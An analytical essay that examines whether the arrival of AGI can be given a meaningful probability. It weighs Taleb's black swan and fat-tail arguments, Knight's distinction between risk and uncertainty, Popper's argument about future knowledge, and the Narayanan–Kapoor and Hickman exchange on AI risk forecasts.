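Because black swans are unpredictable, Taleb advises people to adjust to their existence rather than try to forecast them. That means keeping reserves, avoiding heavy debt, and not making a system so efficient that it has no slack. People can also increase their exposure to good surprises, for example by trying many inexpensive experiments that could have very large benefits.

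### The argument applied to AGI

The best-known essay applying the black swan idea to AGI is Stephen McAleese's *AGI as a black swan event*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2022. McAleese offers the black swan as one way of thinking about AGI, which may not fit, and asks what would follow if it did.

McAleese contrasts predicting AGI with guessing a stranger's height. We can be confident that an adult we have never met is between one and two metres tall, because there are plenty of measurements and heights follow a bell curve, on which extreme values are very rare. Technological breakthroughs often happen only once, and a few discoveries account for much of the impact of research, so forecasters have no comparable data. Nobody knows how hard AGI is to build, which trends lead to it or how close it is. The first AGI may also have such an odd mix of strengths and weaknesses that people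 don't recognise it.

As evidence, the essay cites eminent people who were wrong just before a breakthrough. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. Wilbur Wright predicted that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it.

These stories are good evidence that experts can be badly wrong about how far away a technology is, even when they are building it. But the stories are selected, and someone could as easily collect predictions of breakthroughs that never came. Taleb himself warns in *On the Plumage of Birds* that a string of quotations from dead authorities proves nothing, because one can always find another who said the opposite.

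Even taken at face value, the stories don't show that probabilities are useless. Rutherford and Wright were both too sure that success was remote, so the lesson is to put more probability on an early breakthrough. McAleese similarly advises that a reader who sees a forecast of a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2040 should suspect that the plausible dates are spread very widely, and should prepare for it to arrive much earlier or much later.

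### Whether AGI would be an outlier

AGI fits Taleb's first condition least well, because people have been trying to build it and forecasting its date for decades, with the human brain as a working example. A reader commenting on McAleese's essay objected that AGI "has been predicted for ages, just not the exact shape or timing". The essay also describes AGI as a known unknown, a gap in knowledge that people are aware of, whereas black swans usually come from gaps that nobody has noticed.

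The economist John Kay made a similar distinction in *Coronavirus* (2020), which lists runaway AI, pandemics and climate change among the threats "we can at least perceive". Europeans, by contrast, had not imagined a black swan. People do bet on AGI, but Kay points out that no one on the first convict ships to Australia would have offered a bet about the colour of the swans there.

Taleb has applied the term just as strictly. According to the New Yorker article *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan*, he was irritated in 2020 when people called COVID-19 a black swan, because he and others had warned of such a pandemic. By that standard, AGI should not count as a black swan either, because people have warned about it for decades.

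Someone could still call AGI a black swan by arguing that its date or form will be the surprise. Taleb's definition allows this because it depends on what the observer knows. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the people who planned them. AGI in 2035 would astonish Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who gave their demanding version of it a 0.4 percent chance by 2043, but it wouldn't astonish Kokotajlo. A company's researchers might see it coming months before the public did.

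But if whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer, then calling AGI one is a claim about somebody's expectations. To decide whether AGI would be a black swan for Kokotajlo or for Sanders, we have to know roughly how likely each of them thought it was. Even if AGI were a black swan for someone whose probability was far too low, it wouldn't follow that nobody should have a probability.

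Most people on both sides accept that AGI would have an extreme impact. The main dissenters think it would spread slowly and change the economy no faster than electricity did, so they have no reason to call it a black swan.

Taleb's third condition, that the event looks predictable afterwards, can't be checked until AGI exists. Dated forecasts should make it harder for people to misremember what they expected. But published forecasts range from the next few years to never, so whenever AGI arrives, somebody will have named roughly the right year. People could then cite that forecast as evidence that the date had been obvious. To avoid that mistake, they would have to look at all the forecasts, including the many that were wrong.

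### If AGI never comes

In a footnote, *On the Plumage of Birds* adds that a black swan can also be the failure of an expected event to happen. Suppose that by 2126 researchers have tried every promising method, with no war or ban to stop them, and every method has failed because of an obstacle nobody had thought of. That would be a black swan for anyone who had been nearly certain of AGI. It would be less of a surprise to a forecaster who had given AGI an 80 percent chance, because that forecast left a one in five chance that AGI would not arrive.

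A sceptic who expects no AGI next year because there has been none in seventy years is reasoning like the turkey in Taleb's example, and so is an enthusiast who expects METR's time horizon to keep doubling because it has doubled so far. Taleb's argument gives both a reason to be less confident, but it doesn't favour early AGI over late AGI or none.

The black swan objection counts most strongly against probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent. A person who takes it seriously might move from 99 percent to 85, or from 0.1 percent to 5, to allow for things nobody has thought of. Choosing the size of that allowance is itself a judgement about probability.

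### A probability is not a payoff

A more technical version of Taleb's objection is that a yes-or-no forecast leaves out the size of each outcome. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, tells of a trader who says the market will probably rise, and whose boss is furious to discover that the trader has bet on a fall. The forecast and the bet are consistent. If there is a 90 percent chance that the market rises by 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it falls by 20 percent, a rise is likely, but the average change is a loss of 1.1 percent, so the trader is right to bet on a fall.

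The gap between probability and payoff is small for quantities like height or lifespan, where extreme values are limited. By the figures in *The Fourth Quadrant*, a woman in a rich country who reaches 79 can expect about ten more years, and one who reaches 90 can expect fewer than five. But a war's expected death toll is about twice any level it has already passed, so a war that kills more than 5 million people should be expected to kill about 10 million or more, and one that kills more than 500 million, about a billion.

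Quantities that behave like this have fat tails, which means that extreme values are common enough to dominate the total. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. Among events that exceed some threshold *K*, the share that also exceeds a larger value *x* is

(*K*/*x*)^α,

where the exponent α determines how fat the tail is, and a lower α means a fatter tail. The mean size of the events beyond *K* is *K* itself, which they all reach, plus the average amount by which they overshoot it. Adding up the overshoot gives *K*/(α − 1) when α is above 1, so

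mean beyond *K* = *K* + *K*/(α − 1) = α*K*/(α − 1).

| Exponent α | Median beyond *K* | Mean beyond *K* | Share of these events above 10*K* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3*K* | 1.5*K* | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.4*K* | 2*K* | 1% |
| 1.5 | 1.6*K* | 3*K* | 3% |
| 1.1 | 1.9*K* | 11*K* | 8% |

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a disaster that kills more than a million people. If α is 2, such a disaster kills 2 million on average, so the expected number of deaths is 100,000. If α is 1.1, the average is 11 million and the expected number is 550,000. A forecaster could get the 5 percent right and still not know which average is correct. Past disasters may not help much, because the median disaster is nearly the same size in both cases. Most of the difference between the averages comes from rare, extremely large disasters that a short record probably doesn't include.

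When α is 1 or less, the formula gives no finite mean. Real disasters have a limit, since a war can't kill more people than are alive, but when α is this low, their average size depends almost entirely on the few that come close to that limit.

### The exchange between Taleb and Tetlock

Taleb's opponent in the debate over forecasting is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania. Tetlock ran forecasting tournaments for the American intelligence agencies and identified "superforecasters", the participants with the best records. In 2013 the two co-wrote *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, in which they agreed that most real risks have open-ended payoffs that yes-or-no questions capture poorly. They also wrote that yes-or-no bets are "largely immune" to black swan effects.

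The dispute began during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) criticised researchers who tried to predict a single figure for deaths, and others who wanted better data before acting. They estimated that the tail exponent for pandemic deaths is below 1, which means that past pandemics have no stable average on which to base a forecast. Even with an exponent of about 1.13, estimating the mean as reliably as one can from 30 observations of a bell curve would take 10¹⁴ observations.

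Taleb and colleagues accepted that people can forecast whether a variable will exceed a threshold, even when they can't forecast its average. But they thought such forecasts useless for managing risk, and called the use of forecasting tournaments for this purpose the "superforecasting" masquerade. They noted that Dutch engineers build dykes for extreme sea levels rather than the average. For risks that multiply and could threaten a whole society, they wanted evidence of safety before anyone accepts the risk, not just a lack of evidence of harm.

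Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would be settled soon, with outcomes experts considered 10 to 90 percent likely. They were never meant to measure extreme risks. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the programme's error scores were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of its competitors and comparison groups.

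Tetlock and colleagues mainly argued that precaution also requires estimating probabilities. Taleb and colleagues had admitted that some alleged risks are frivolous, and Tetlock's group replied that identifying those means judging how likely they are. Otherwise anyone with a frightening story could block a technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. More accurate forecasts also reduce false alarms. In an illustration based on earlier tournament results, ordinary forecasters who catch half of the real threats raise false alarms in 31 percent of the other cases, while superforecasters do so in only 16 percent.

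Tetlock and colleagues conceded that this skill may shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody knew how quickly. They also challenged Taleb to publish the results of his investment strategies, which are designed to profit from market crashes.

*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) rejected the challenge, saying that one fund's record can't settle a mathematical question, and asked why the superforecasters weren't rich. Their wealth is hardly better evidence of skill than the fund's record, since both are financial results.

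Their mathematical argument is stronger. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so errors in it are limited, but harm may have no practical limit. A small error in the probability can therefore correspond to a huge error in the harm. If the tail exponent α is 0.5, for example, the death toll with a 1 percent chance of being exceeded is four times the toll with a 2 percent chance. They also object that a word like "war" doesn't define an event, since a war can kill 200 people or a million. They ask what anyone would do differently after learning that the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea was 17 percent rather than 15.

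Such a small correction may well change nothing. It raises the expected harm by about 13 percent, while lowering α from 2 to 1.1 multiplies it by five and a half. But expected harm is the probability of crossing the threshold multiplied by the mean harm beyond it, so a large error in the probability matters as much as a large error in the mean. Tetlock and colleagues asked what an American president might have done in late 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1 percent to 10 percent, which would multiply the expected harm by ten.

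Disagreements about AGI look more like the pandemic example than the South China Sea one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for 2043, even after adjusting for their stricter definition, is about a fifth of the top of the contest judges' range. Narrowing a gap that large would be useful even if nobody knew how much harm AGI might do.

### What this means for arrival and for consequences

Whether AGI exists by 2126 is a yes-or-no question, given a fixed definition and a way to settle it. Taleb himself says that fat tails don't prevent people from forecasting such questions. There may be reasons unrelated to fat tails to distrust a probability for AGI's arrival, such as the claim that nobody can predict a discovery before making it.

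The waiting time for AGI may itself have a fat tail, as it does in Davidson's model from the previous section. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and seventy years of failure, the chance that AGI takes more than *m* further years is 369/(369 + *m*). For long waits, this chance falls in proportion to 1/*m*, like a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. The average wait is therefore infinite, but the model still gives a 21 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2126.

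Predicting how capable AI systems will be is harder than predicting when they will reach a given level. Taleb and colleagues show that small errors in an epidemic's growth rate become very large errors in the number of deaths, and the same arithmetic applies to METR's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 10,000-fold in four years. If it doubles every 6.5 months, it grows about 170-fold, so the two forecasts of its length differ by a factor of about sixty. But the horizon would reach career-length tasks in about three and a half years at the faster rate and six at the slower, which differ by less than a factor of two.

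Taleb's objection is strongest when applied to AGI's consequences. "AGI arrives" covers both a system that barely meets the definition and is very expensive to run, and one that quickly leads to something far more capable. The effects could range from modest economic growth to human extinction, which McAleese lists among the possibilities. A 50 percent chance of AGI by some date is therefore very little help in estimating how much good or harm to expect, and multiplying it by the harm from a "typical" AGI would be a mistake if there is no typical one.

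Taleb's preferred methods can't estimate the size of AGI's effects. For pandemics, Taleb and colleagues could estimate the tail from centuries of death tolls. There have been no AGIs, so nobody can estimate a tail exponent for their effects, or even show that a Pareto distribution is the right model. Other technologies might serve as a reference class, but choosing among them would require the same kind of judgement that Davidson made about AGI's arrival. Taleb recommends treating risks whose distribution is unknown as fat-tailed when making decisions, which is a sensible precaution but not evidence that they are fat-tailed.

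That leaves the advice to prepare instead of predicting. Some preparations don't depend on when or whether AGI arrives. For example, Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End* reports that in February 2026 Taleb warned that the rise in AI shares was fragile and told investors to protect themselves against a fall. But spare capacity is little help in a disaster that kills everyone. McAleese doubts that resilience is enough for AGI and would rather imagine a wide range of scenarios in advance.

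Costly preparations also require some view of how likely AGI is. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrived by 2040. On average, it is worth buying if the chance of AGI by then is above 5 percent. If fat tails make the average damage five times as large, it is worth buying if the chance is above 1 percent. Taleb's argument is a reason to act on lower probabilities, but a government with a limited budget still has to judge whether the chance is above 1 percent.

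## The objection that discoveries and unprecedented events cannot be forecast

Taleb accepts that people can forecast yes-or-no questions, even when they can't estimate how much good or harm would follow. Other critics think some yes-or-no questions have no usable probability. Economists raised this objection about business and war in the 1920s and 1930s, philosophers later raised it about scientific discoveries, and two computer scientists raised it in 2024 about the chance that AI will destroy humanity. Their arguments are good reasons to distrust precise or confident forecasts of AGI, but they don't show that it's impossible to estimate how likely AGI is to arrive.

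### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) wanted to explain why businesses make profits. He reasoned that a loss with a known frequency is just another cost. If a wine merchant knows that one bottle in a hundred will break, the merchant can charge about 1 percent more and lose nothing. Profits and losses come from what nobody can price this way.

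Knight thought that people could calculate some probabilities in advance, as with dice, and find others by counting, as an insurer counts how many houses burn down. Otherwise they rely on what he called estimates. His example is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory, a decision so particular that there aren't enough similar cases to count. He called the chances that people can calculate or count "risk" and the rest "uncertainty." By this definition AGI falls under uncertainty, since no theory gives its probability and there are no earlier AGIs to count.

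John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction in *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), an article answering critics of his best-known book. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain and the weather is only moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty are the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about these, and that no scientific method gives a probability for them.

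People have to make decisions anyway, and Keynes described three ways they do it. They treat the present as a better guide to the future than experience justifies, they assume current prices and opinions sum up the future correctly, and they copy everyone else. All three are common in discussions of AGI, where people extend METR's trend, read share prices as evidence, or quote the median answer to a survey. Keynes warned that expectations with such weak foundations can change suddenly and violently. If he was right, agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks, because some may be copying others.

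But people in 1937 knew something about Keynes's examples. Nobody could have calculated the chance of a European war, but a sensible person would have thought a war between Germany and France more likely than one between Sweden and Norway. The same person would probably have thought a German war within ten years more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with one red ball in 100, and less likely than drawing one from an urn with 99. Those two comparisons put the probability of war roughly between 1% and 99%. Keynes himself had argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that people can rank some probabilities that they cannot measure.

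Knight also made concessions that matter for AGI. He wrote that nothing in experience is absolutely unique, so people can always find a class of similar cases if they interpret "similar" loosely enough. Risk and uncertainty therefore differ in degree. He also admitted that if a man has to bet on an urn of red and black balls without knowing how many there are of each, he must act as though the two colours were equally likely.

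Knight's most important concession is that, for a decision about a single case, there is "no difference for conduct" between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty. An insurer that covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire this year, can expect about ten fires and plan for them, but the owner of one house will either have a fire or not, with no other houses to average over. Knight added that few decisions are truly isolated, because a person makes many in a lifetime and the errors partly cancel. The exception is a decision that stakes someone's life or whole fortune.

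AGI will arrive only once, so someone choosing a career is in the same position as the homeowner and has to act on some view of how likely AGI is, whether or not anyone could have calculated it. Knight's distinction is therefore a poor reason to refuse to give a probability for AGI, but a better reason not to trust that probability very far. In Knight's account, a business owner forms an estimate, judges how good it is, and acts on both. A forecaster who puts AGI at 40 percent by some date has done only half of this until they also say how far wrong the 40 might be.

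Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay about the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, disputes this use of personal probabilities. It argues that turning Knight's uncertainty into a degree of belief produces a number that looks like a measured risk but lacks the checks that make measured risks trustworthy. Its example of a good probability comes from John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children died before age six. Anyone could repeat his sums, and the next year's records could prove him wrong.

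The essay's test of a probability is whether events can correct it. A forecast of AGI does better on this test than a forecast of extinction, though much worse than Graunt's. The essay praises researchers who predicted that larger models would keep improving in a regular way, because events could have refuted that prediction. If a forecaster gives a probability for AGI by 2050 and also predicts what AI systems will be able to do in 2027 and 2030, events can repeatedly correct the reasoning behind all three forecasts. Someone who says only "60 percent by 2126" gets no such correction along the way, and hardly anyone now alive will be able to check the forecast.

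Knight anticipated this kind of evidence too, observing that people often judge a prediction by how well the forecaster has predicted other things. This treats the forecaster's past judgements as the class of similar cases. Knight added that the record counts mainly within a more or less defined field. A good record of predicting next year's AI models is some reason to trust a person's forecasts for the next decade, but very little reason to trust those for the 2090s.

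### Tomorrow's knowledge

Knight and Keynes said that people lack the information to calculate some probabilities. The philosopher Karl Popper made a stronger claim in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that logic alone makes the course of history unpredictable. He was attacking "historicism", his word for the belief that scientific laws reveal where history is going, and Marxism was his main example. *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives an outline of his proof:

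1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper supported the second step by pointing out that if we knew today what we will only discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it.

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age conversation. One person predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within the next ten years, and the other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, spokes and axle, then realises that they have just invented the wheel by describing it, so nobody will invent it in the next ten years.

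The physicist David Deutsch built on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls a conclusion about the future a "prediction" if it follows from a good explanation of how things work, and a "prophecy" if it is presented as knowledge of something nobody can know yet. The chance of dying in a game of Russian roulette can be predicted, because the players know how many chambers and bullets the revolver has. Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population would always press against the food supply, could not have allowed for artificial fertiliser and modern crop breeding, because nobody had invented them. In 2020 the machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani used these ideas against longtermism, the view that the most important effects of our actions are on the distant future. If Masrani is right that long-run forecasts are prophecy, a probability for AGI by 2126 looks like prophecy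 too, since AGI may need discoveries that nobody has made.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* replies that Popper's second step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later but don't know now, then nobody knows any of it now. The article compares this to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know the answers to questions whose answers they don't know. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition can't show how much of what people will know in 2126 is impossible to anticipate today.

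The article also mentions, without relying on it, that people in the early twentieth century predicted television before they knew how to build one. This example bears more directly on AGI. MacIntyre's speaker invents the wheel because predicting the wheel by name means having to describe it to the listener. If the speaker had predicted only that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads, nobody would have invented anything. The definition of AGI used here likewise specifies what a machine must be able to do and leaves open how it works, so predicting AGI does not require knowing its design.

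Popper's argument therefore rules out predicting the content of a discovery but not predicting that somebody will make one. Popper himself accepted that people could still predict what would happen in society under given conditions. One premise of the argument is that knowledge will keep growing in important ways, so anyone who applies the argument to the next hundred years is already forecasting that people will make major discoveries in that time.

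Forecasters need some idea of what they are forecasting. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* quotes the example of the ancient Romans, who had never thought of an electronic computer and so could not predict how computers would affect society. They could not have given a probability for the arrival of computers either. People today have a concept of AGI, but they may have no concept of the discovery that will most affect whether it arrives.

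In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre had already argued, much more broadly, that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social events lack, so attempts to explain society scientifically are bound to fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected the argument and noted that it would leave no room for any social science. A forecaster who gives AGI a 40 percent credence can stay out of this dispute, because they are claiming only that the evidence favours one outcome over another to a certain degree, not that they have found a law of history.

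### The comparison with Fermat's Last Theorem

A better version of the objection is that even if people can foresee a discovery, they can't tell how far away it is. A participant in an online discussion of long-run forecasting argued this by comparing AGI with Fermat's Last Theorem, which is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed to have a proof in about 1637, but Andrew Wiles did not publish the first correct one until 1995.

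Wiles had announced a proof in 1993 that turned out to have a gap. On the morning of 19 September 1994, he was almost ready to give up and was taking a last look at why his method had failed when he suddenly saw how to repair it. Nobody was better placed to judge how close the proof was, yet he had not foreseen it. The participant concluded that the distance to AGI is just as unknowable. We might be where Wiles was that morning, or we might be missing several deep ideas.

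The story is good evidence that nobody can predict the day of a discovery, but much weaker evidence that nobody can make forecasts over longer periods. Someone who gave Wiles a 1 percent chance of success each day would have been 99 percent sure every morning, including the morning of the proof, that he would fail that day, but also 97 percent sure that he would succeed within a year. Wiles himself was deciding whether to continue, which he did, rather than trying to give an accurate probability.

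Evidence that a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was coming also appeared long before the proof itself. In 1986 Ken Ribet showed that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which many mathematicians were already studying. His result gave mathematicians a place to look, though not the missing idea, and it persuaded Wiles to start work on a proof. After Ribet's result, a mathematician could sensibly have raised the probability of a proof within a century.

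In the same discussion, another participant asked whether the objector would be equally happy to bet for or against a commercially viable fusion power plant by 2030, at odds of 100 to 1 either way. The objector had a preference but said it reflected only a feeling and nothing about the state of the science. This is hard to accept, because anyone who would rather bet against the plant can point out that no fusion plant has ever sold electricity and that large power stations take years to build. Both facts would still be relevant if somebody had a flash of insight tomorrow.

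Participants also argued about successful predictions of discoveries. Dmitri Mendeleev used his periodic table to predict several unknown elements, and chemists found one of them, gallium, in 1875. The objector answered that Mendeleev had already made the important discovery, the pattern in the table, and that the new elements only filled its gaps. Likewise, Szilard could foresee nuclear weapons because physicists had recently discovered the neutron. On this view, people can forecast a technology only after somebody has had the crucial idea, when most of the remaining work is engineering.

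If that is right, how well anyone can forecast AGI depends on whether the crucial ideas already exist. Someone who thinks larger and better-trained versions of present systems will be enough can treat the remaining work as engineering and estimate how long it will take. Someone who thinks a new idea is needed has less to go on, but still has some evidence, because famous problems have a history as a group even though each has its own solution. That is why Davidson could use mathematical conjectures as a reference class.

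The history of a group can mislead too, because a discovery may change how fast other discoveries come. When Davidson published in 2021, people had proved the famous conjectures more or less unaided. In November 2026, as Williams reported, a mathematician and an AI system together produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the old rate of proofs is probably now too low. An unforeseen discovery could also bring AGI much sooner than we would expect from its history, or reveal an obstacle that delays it. Popper's argument gives forecasters a reason to spread their probability over a wide range of dates and to be suspicious of anyone confident of a particular decade.

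### From extinction to arrival

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more practical objection. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in July 2024, they largely accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but argue that some of these probabilities are too poorly supported for governments to use. Their argument is about the probability that AI will cause human extinction, so each part of it needs checking before anyone applies it to the arrival of AGI.

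Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. Induction needs a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. It works well for car insurers, whose estimates might vary by only 20 percent depending on which past drivers they use. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these is informative about whether people will develop superintelligent AI or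 lose control of it.

The first half of that answer is about arrival, so Narayanan and Kapoor would probably distrust Davidson's reference classes too. But AGI has closer precedents than extinction does, since scientists have often tried to build ambitious technologies and either succeeded or failed. Davidson's plausible starting points gave AGI a 9 to 37 percent chance by 2126. That fourfold range is far worse than an insurer's 20 percent, but much narrower than the range for extinction, where Narayanan and Kapoor found credible forecasts that differed by a factor of at least 100.

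Choosing a reference class is a problem even for a forecaster who treats a probability as a personal belief. Cosmos Institute cites Hajek's argument that the problem affects every interpretation of probability, because anyone judging a single event has to decide what kind of event it is. Someone who sees AGI as one more ambitious research project will start from a different number than someone who sees it as a transformation on the scale of farming, and no rule determines which of them is right.

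Deduction needs a theory that links what people can observe to what they want to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor cite asteroid risk as a case where this works. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Combining these estimates gives a probability for a catastrophe that nobody has seen.

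No theory of this quality exists for AI, so the objection applies fully to AGI's arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a weak theory is the assumption that AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, which is the starting point for forecasts like Cotra's. They consider it far more tenuous than anything in the study of asteroids. The later steps of such a forecast can also go far wrong, as when Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress proved several times too slow.

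That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Knight had a similar complaint about social scientists who took too seriously Lord Kelvin's saying that knowledge without measurement is meagre. He said that in practice the saying meant "if you cannot measure, measure anyhow!" (quoted in Mises Wire).

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, and those who succeeded earned money. The experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts gave 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too small to see on the graph. Few people changed their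 minds. Their written explanations were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as whether a machine would look for resources on Earth or in space.

Probabilities for AGI also rest on judgement, but people can check that judgement against events along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for what they call milestones, such as a benchmark score or an economic effect. They say that a forecaster's success in predicting earlier milestones is evidence that the forecaster will predict later ones well. Their argument that scoring rules can't detect exaggerated estimates of very small risks also matters less here, because most forecasts give AGI within a century a probability that is not very small.

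AGI is a milestone only if people can agree on when someone has reached it. This is a bigger problem for forecasts of AGI than for forecasts of extinction, which is easy to define. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040, which more than 1,300 forecasters had given a 96 percent chance. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity as good results in graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Such results, they say, don't even predict whether AI will replace workers.

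Whoever writes a question about AGI therefore has to compromise between breadth and ease of judging. An exam is easy to mark but covers a small part of intellectual work. A definition such as "nearly all intellectual work" covers what people care about, but people could disagree about whether a given machine meets it. A forecaster could then be right about what machines will do and still appear wrong because the judges interpreted the definition differently from the forecaster.

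### "Negligible" is a forecast too

A month later, Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus and so had an interest in the matter, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She pointed out that everyone makes claims about the future, including people who refuse to use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write about what governments should do if the risk is "negligible", but people interpret such words differently. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to common phrases of this kind, their answers varied widely.

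Narayanan and Kapoor think numbers have the same defect. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would have reserved the word for a probability about a thousand times lower. But this example helps Hickman's case more than theirs, because Khan's number revealed a disagreement that the word "optimist" had concealed.

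Hickman also argues that numbers help people reason about events with no good reference class. In one illustration, a sceptic puts extinction from AI at one in a million and a worrier puts it at 10 percent. They agree they would be more concerned if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1 percent chance, and the worrier 80 percent. Hickman suggests that if the attack happened, the sceptic might raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand and the worrier only to 10.2 percent, because the worrier already expected it.

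The sceptic's figures are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of the attack, followed by a one in a thousand chance of extinction, comes to one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total of one in a million. To be consistent with that total, the sceptic could raise the estimate to at most one in 10,000 after an attack. But the mistake is an argument for using numbers, because nobody could have noticed it if the sceptic had said only that the risk was negligible now and would be worrying after an attack.

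Narayanan and Kapoor complain that repeating the tournament might have produced different numbers. Hickman considers this an advantage, because forecasts should change as evidence arrives, and gives the example of Metaculus's forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecast was 34 percent on 15 December 2021. It rose to 45 percent by 28 January 2022 and 70 percent on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Over the same weeks, one magazine reported that an invasion was unlikely, President Biden called it a "distinct possibility", and an Al Jazeera headline said that it would not happen. Readers would have found it hard to combine these statements into one view.

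This is a single example, chosen by someone who knew that it had turned out well. The forecasters also had satellite pictures of Russian troops, an earlier Russian attack on Ukraine for comparison, and only a few weeks to wait. The example shows that numbers are easier to track than headlines, but not that a number for AGI is reliable. It also answers only part of the complaint. A forecast should change in response to new evidence, but not because different people took part or somebody reworded the question.

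Hickman's point about vague words leads to a more general reply. If the evidence is too weak for anyone to honestly give AGI a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2126, it is also too weak for anyone to honestly call it very unlikely by then. "Very unlikely" is a low probability expressed in words, so it needs a reference class, a theory or a trustworthy judgement just as much as 60 percent does.

A reader made a similar point in a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which says that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. The reader asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable. The same question applies to anyone who argues that nobody can forecast AGI and then dismisses it as science fiction. Someone who declines both to give a number and to call AGI unlikely is being consistent, so long as their plans don't treat AGI as unlikely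 either.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the two sides do not have the same burden of proof. In a liberal democracy, they argue, a government should not limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Someone offering odds on a horse race does not have to explain them, since other people can decline the bet. But if a government stopped companies from releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify, the people who lost out would be entitled to reasons they could examine for themselves, and a forecaster's intuition is not such a reason, even if the forecaster turns out to be right.

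This is a strong argument about what governments may do, but it doesn't make a low probability of AGI more accurate than a high one. The burden of proof may explain why a government should not restrict AI on weak evidence, but Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would increase the risk needs its own evidence. Many decisions that depend on AGI also don't restrict anyone, such as what to teach children who will still be working in the 2080s. A school system that assumes there will be no AGI relies on a forecast as much as one that assumes there will be. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts for lower-stakes decisions, such as how to prepare for economic disruption, need not satisfy every reasonable person.

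Cosmos Institute adds that institutions often act without settling on one probability. They pay for several approaches at once, choose cheap, reversible measures, and wait for visible progress before spending more. This is sensible advice for AGI, but someone still has to decide how much to spend and what progress would justify spending more.

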